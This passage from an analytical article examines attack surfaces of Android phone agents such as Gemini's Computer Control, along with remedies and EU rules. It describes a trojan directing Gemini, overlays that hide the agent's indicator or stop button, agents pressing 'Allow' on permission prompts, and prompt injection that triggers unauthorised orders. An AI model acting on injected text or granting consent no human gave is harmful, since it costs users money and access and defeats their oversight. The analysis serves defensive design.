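The trojan might gain more by giving Gemini orders. It can't start a Computer Control session itself, but it could type a request into the Gemini app, and Gemini would then do the work on a display that the user doesn't see. The consent dialog is an obstacle because, according to utzcoz, it uses touch filtering, which on recent versions of Android should also reject presses from services that haven't declared themselves accessibility tools. The dialog doesn't protect a user who has already chosen "Always allow". Gemini would still stop before paying, and the chip would still be visible unless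 the trojan covered it.

Phone agents may help malware most by giving users an innocent explanation for what it does on the screen. Today, someone who sees apps opening and buttons being pressed when no one is touching the phone has good reason to be alarmed. Once people are used to Gemini, a cover screen that reads "Gemini is finishing your task" could be as believable as a fake Android update, and it would also explain the movement on the screen. An app can draw this cover screen without involving Gemini.

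If the trojan doesn't declare itself an accessibility tool, Advanced Protection would remove its access before any of this began. For other users, a restart should end both Gemini's session and the trojan's overlays, although the trojan may start again when the phone does.

### When the agent meets a prompt or a pop-up

A deceptive screen can also fool an agent. An agent trying to finish a task may treat a permission prompt as an obstacle and press "Allow". Android would then record consent that no human gave.

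Computer Control avoids the problem by keeping permission prompts away from the agent. utzcoz found that Android always blocks them on the virtual display. If a food app requests the user's location halfway through an order, Gemini can't grant it. The virtual display also has animations turned off. TapTrap relies on an animation to make a prompt transparent, so it should fail there both because the prompt is blocked and because the animation won't run. Google may have turned animations off simply because a moving screen is hard for an agent to read.

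An accessibility agent works on the main screen, where permission prompts appear. Android's touch filter should reject the agent's press and leave the decision to the user, unless the agent has declared itself an accessibility tool. If it has, Android can't distinguish a grant the user asked for from one the agent made on its own.

Pop-ups inside an app are harder to deal with, because they belong to the app that the user approved. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order from Zomato, it first landed on a screen about dark mode and left it, then added the right dish to the cart, along with a free dessert. The detour and the dessert were harmless. But a shop could also show a pop-up that adds a subscription or an insurance policy, and confining Gemini to the shop's app wouldn't prevent it from accepting.

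The text in an app may also come from strangers, in reviews, messages or advertisements. Google warns of prompt injection, where such text carries instructions aimed at the agent, possibly hidden from the user. Its examples are an order placed without confirmation, a changed delivery address and a message sent through an app's chat. Prompt injection resembles tapjacking, but it misleads the agent instead of the user. The agent deliberately taps a real control because it has been misled about what the user wants.

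Android sets fixed limits on which apps Gemini may open, but the confirmation steps depend on how Gemini interprets the screen. Google writes that Gemini "aims to" ask before it sends a message or changes an address, and that it "may" pause for passwords and payments. Google also lists making a purchase without permission as a possible mistake. It doesn't say in its guidance how often the safeguards fail, so users have no way to judge how closely to watch Gemini.

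Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection, and 9to5Google's *Gemini ‘screen automation’ will place orders, book rides for you on Android* found the instruction to "supervise it closely" in an early version of the Google app. But Google launched the feature with the promise that Gemini would work in the background and leave people free to use their phones. Most people will do that and rely on the chip and the confirmation step instead of close supervision, which makes the weaknesses of both more serious.

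### Remedies

The Google app could ask Android to hide ordinary overlays over its chat and live view, as a banking app can. This would be easy and would protect the two places where an ordinary overlay could interfere, but it wouldn't affect accessibility overlays. For those, Android could move the chip into the layer that protects the camera dot. It could also keep overlays off the notification shade while an agent is working if they come from services that don't declare themselves accessibility tools. Screen readers would keep their full-screen windows. A service that falsely declared itself an accessibility tool would also keep its overlays, and camouflage would still work against the chip.

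Android should refuse injected taps from undeclared services on "Always allow", "Take control" and the final confirmation of a purchase, where such a tap can give away access or money. "Stop task" should accept taps from any source, because a false tap wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while a refused tap could leave someone who operates the phone by voice unable to stop a purchase. Refusing injected taps doesn't protect any button from a transparent overlay, which takes the user's real tap before it reaches the button.

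A hardware key is the best defense against an overlay that covers the stop button, provided that pressing it ends the session at once and doesn't just open a menu that malware could cover. This would work well with Computer Control, because the system process holds the session and can close it without the agent's cooperation. Users already hold the power key to call Gemini, so stopping a session might require a different pattern, such as several quick presses. Some people can't press keys easily, and many would never learn the pattern, so the key should supplement the on-screen button.

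To stop an accessibility agent, the same key would have to switch off the agent's service. Switching off every accessibility service would be simpler but would leave blind users without a screen reader. Android could exempt services that declare themselves accessibility tools, but then the key wouldn't stop any agent that had declared itself one.

An activity log can't stop a task, but it remains available after someone has covered the chip. Google plans to show in Android's Privacy Dashboard which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (August 2026) describes a related page in a beta version, meant to list the agents that can act in apps. The page was still empty, so it was unclear whether accessibility agents would appear there.

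A 24-hour record is short for someone who discovers an unwanted order when the parcel arrives. A longer record is feasible, since utzcoz found that Android keeps seven days of history for AppFunctions, a separate system that lets apps offer particular functions directly to agents. The log would also be more useful if it recorded how each session ended. An entry showing that the user pressed "Stop task" but the session ran for another ten minutes would reveal that the button had been blocked.

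The hardware key and an indicator chip drawn from the system's own record would probably add the most protection, because they don't depend on the agent and rely less on the screen. Hiding ordinary overlays is also worth doing because it takes little work.

### Whether such rules favour Google's agent

Google writes the rules for accessibility access, decides which agents may use Computer Control, and also makes Gemini. Each restriction on accessibility agents removes a way for competitors to do what Gemini does. A rival that followed every rule could still have no way to operate other apps, because Google's documentation limits Computer Control to preloaded assistants. When 9to5Google found the permission's settings page in an Android 16 beta, the Google app was the only app listed.

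The European Commission largely accepted this complaint. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains a decision of 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. By 1 August 2027, Google must open 11 Android features, including screen automation, to competing AI services free of charge. It may not limit access to the default assistant, so the current rule will have to change for rivals covered by the decision. It also may not add unnecessary steps for users of rival services.

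Google may still require agents to meet security standards before they can use screen automation. It must publish the final terms and begin taking applications by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies will certify agents alongside Google.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this returns much of the control to Google. Google approves the independent certifiers and can suspend a certified agent that it believes is harming users. The criteria are also vague. For example, an agent must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is hard for a regulator to check and easy for Google to interpret in its own favour.

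That is a good objection to the certification scheme but a weaker one to the protections. Computer Control confines an agent to approved apps, keeps permission prompts off its display and lets Android end its session, and none of this requires the agent to be Gemini. A rival agent would be safer for its users in the framework than working through accessibility access. Restricting accessibility agents is therefore compatible with opening the framework, provided the framework opens first or at the same time. But Google Play's ban took effect in January 2026, and rivals may have to wait until August 2027 to use the framework.

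The five premises could also make certification less vague. An examiner can freeze an agent, press the stop button and check whether the session closes. They can also make the agent report that it has finished while the session continues, and check whether the chip stays on. Much of what these tests measure is Android's behaviour, so a rival shouldn't fail because of a weakness in Google's code. Gemini should have to take the same tests, and the results should be published. If a phone has several agents, the chip would also have to name the one at work, using the system's record rather than the agent's own label.
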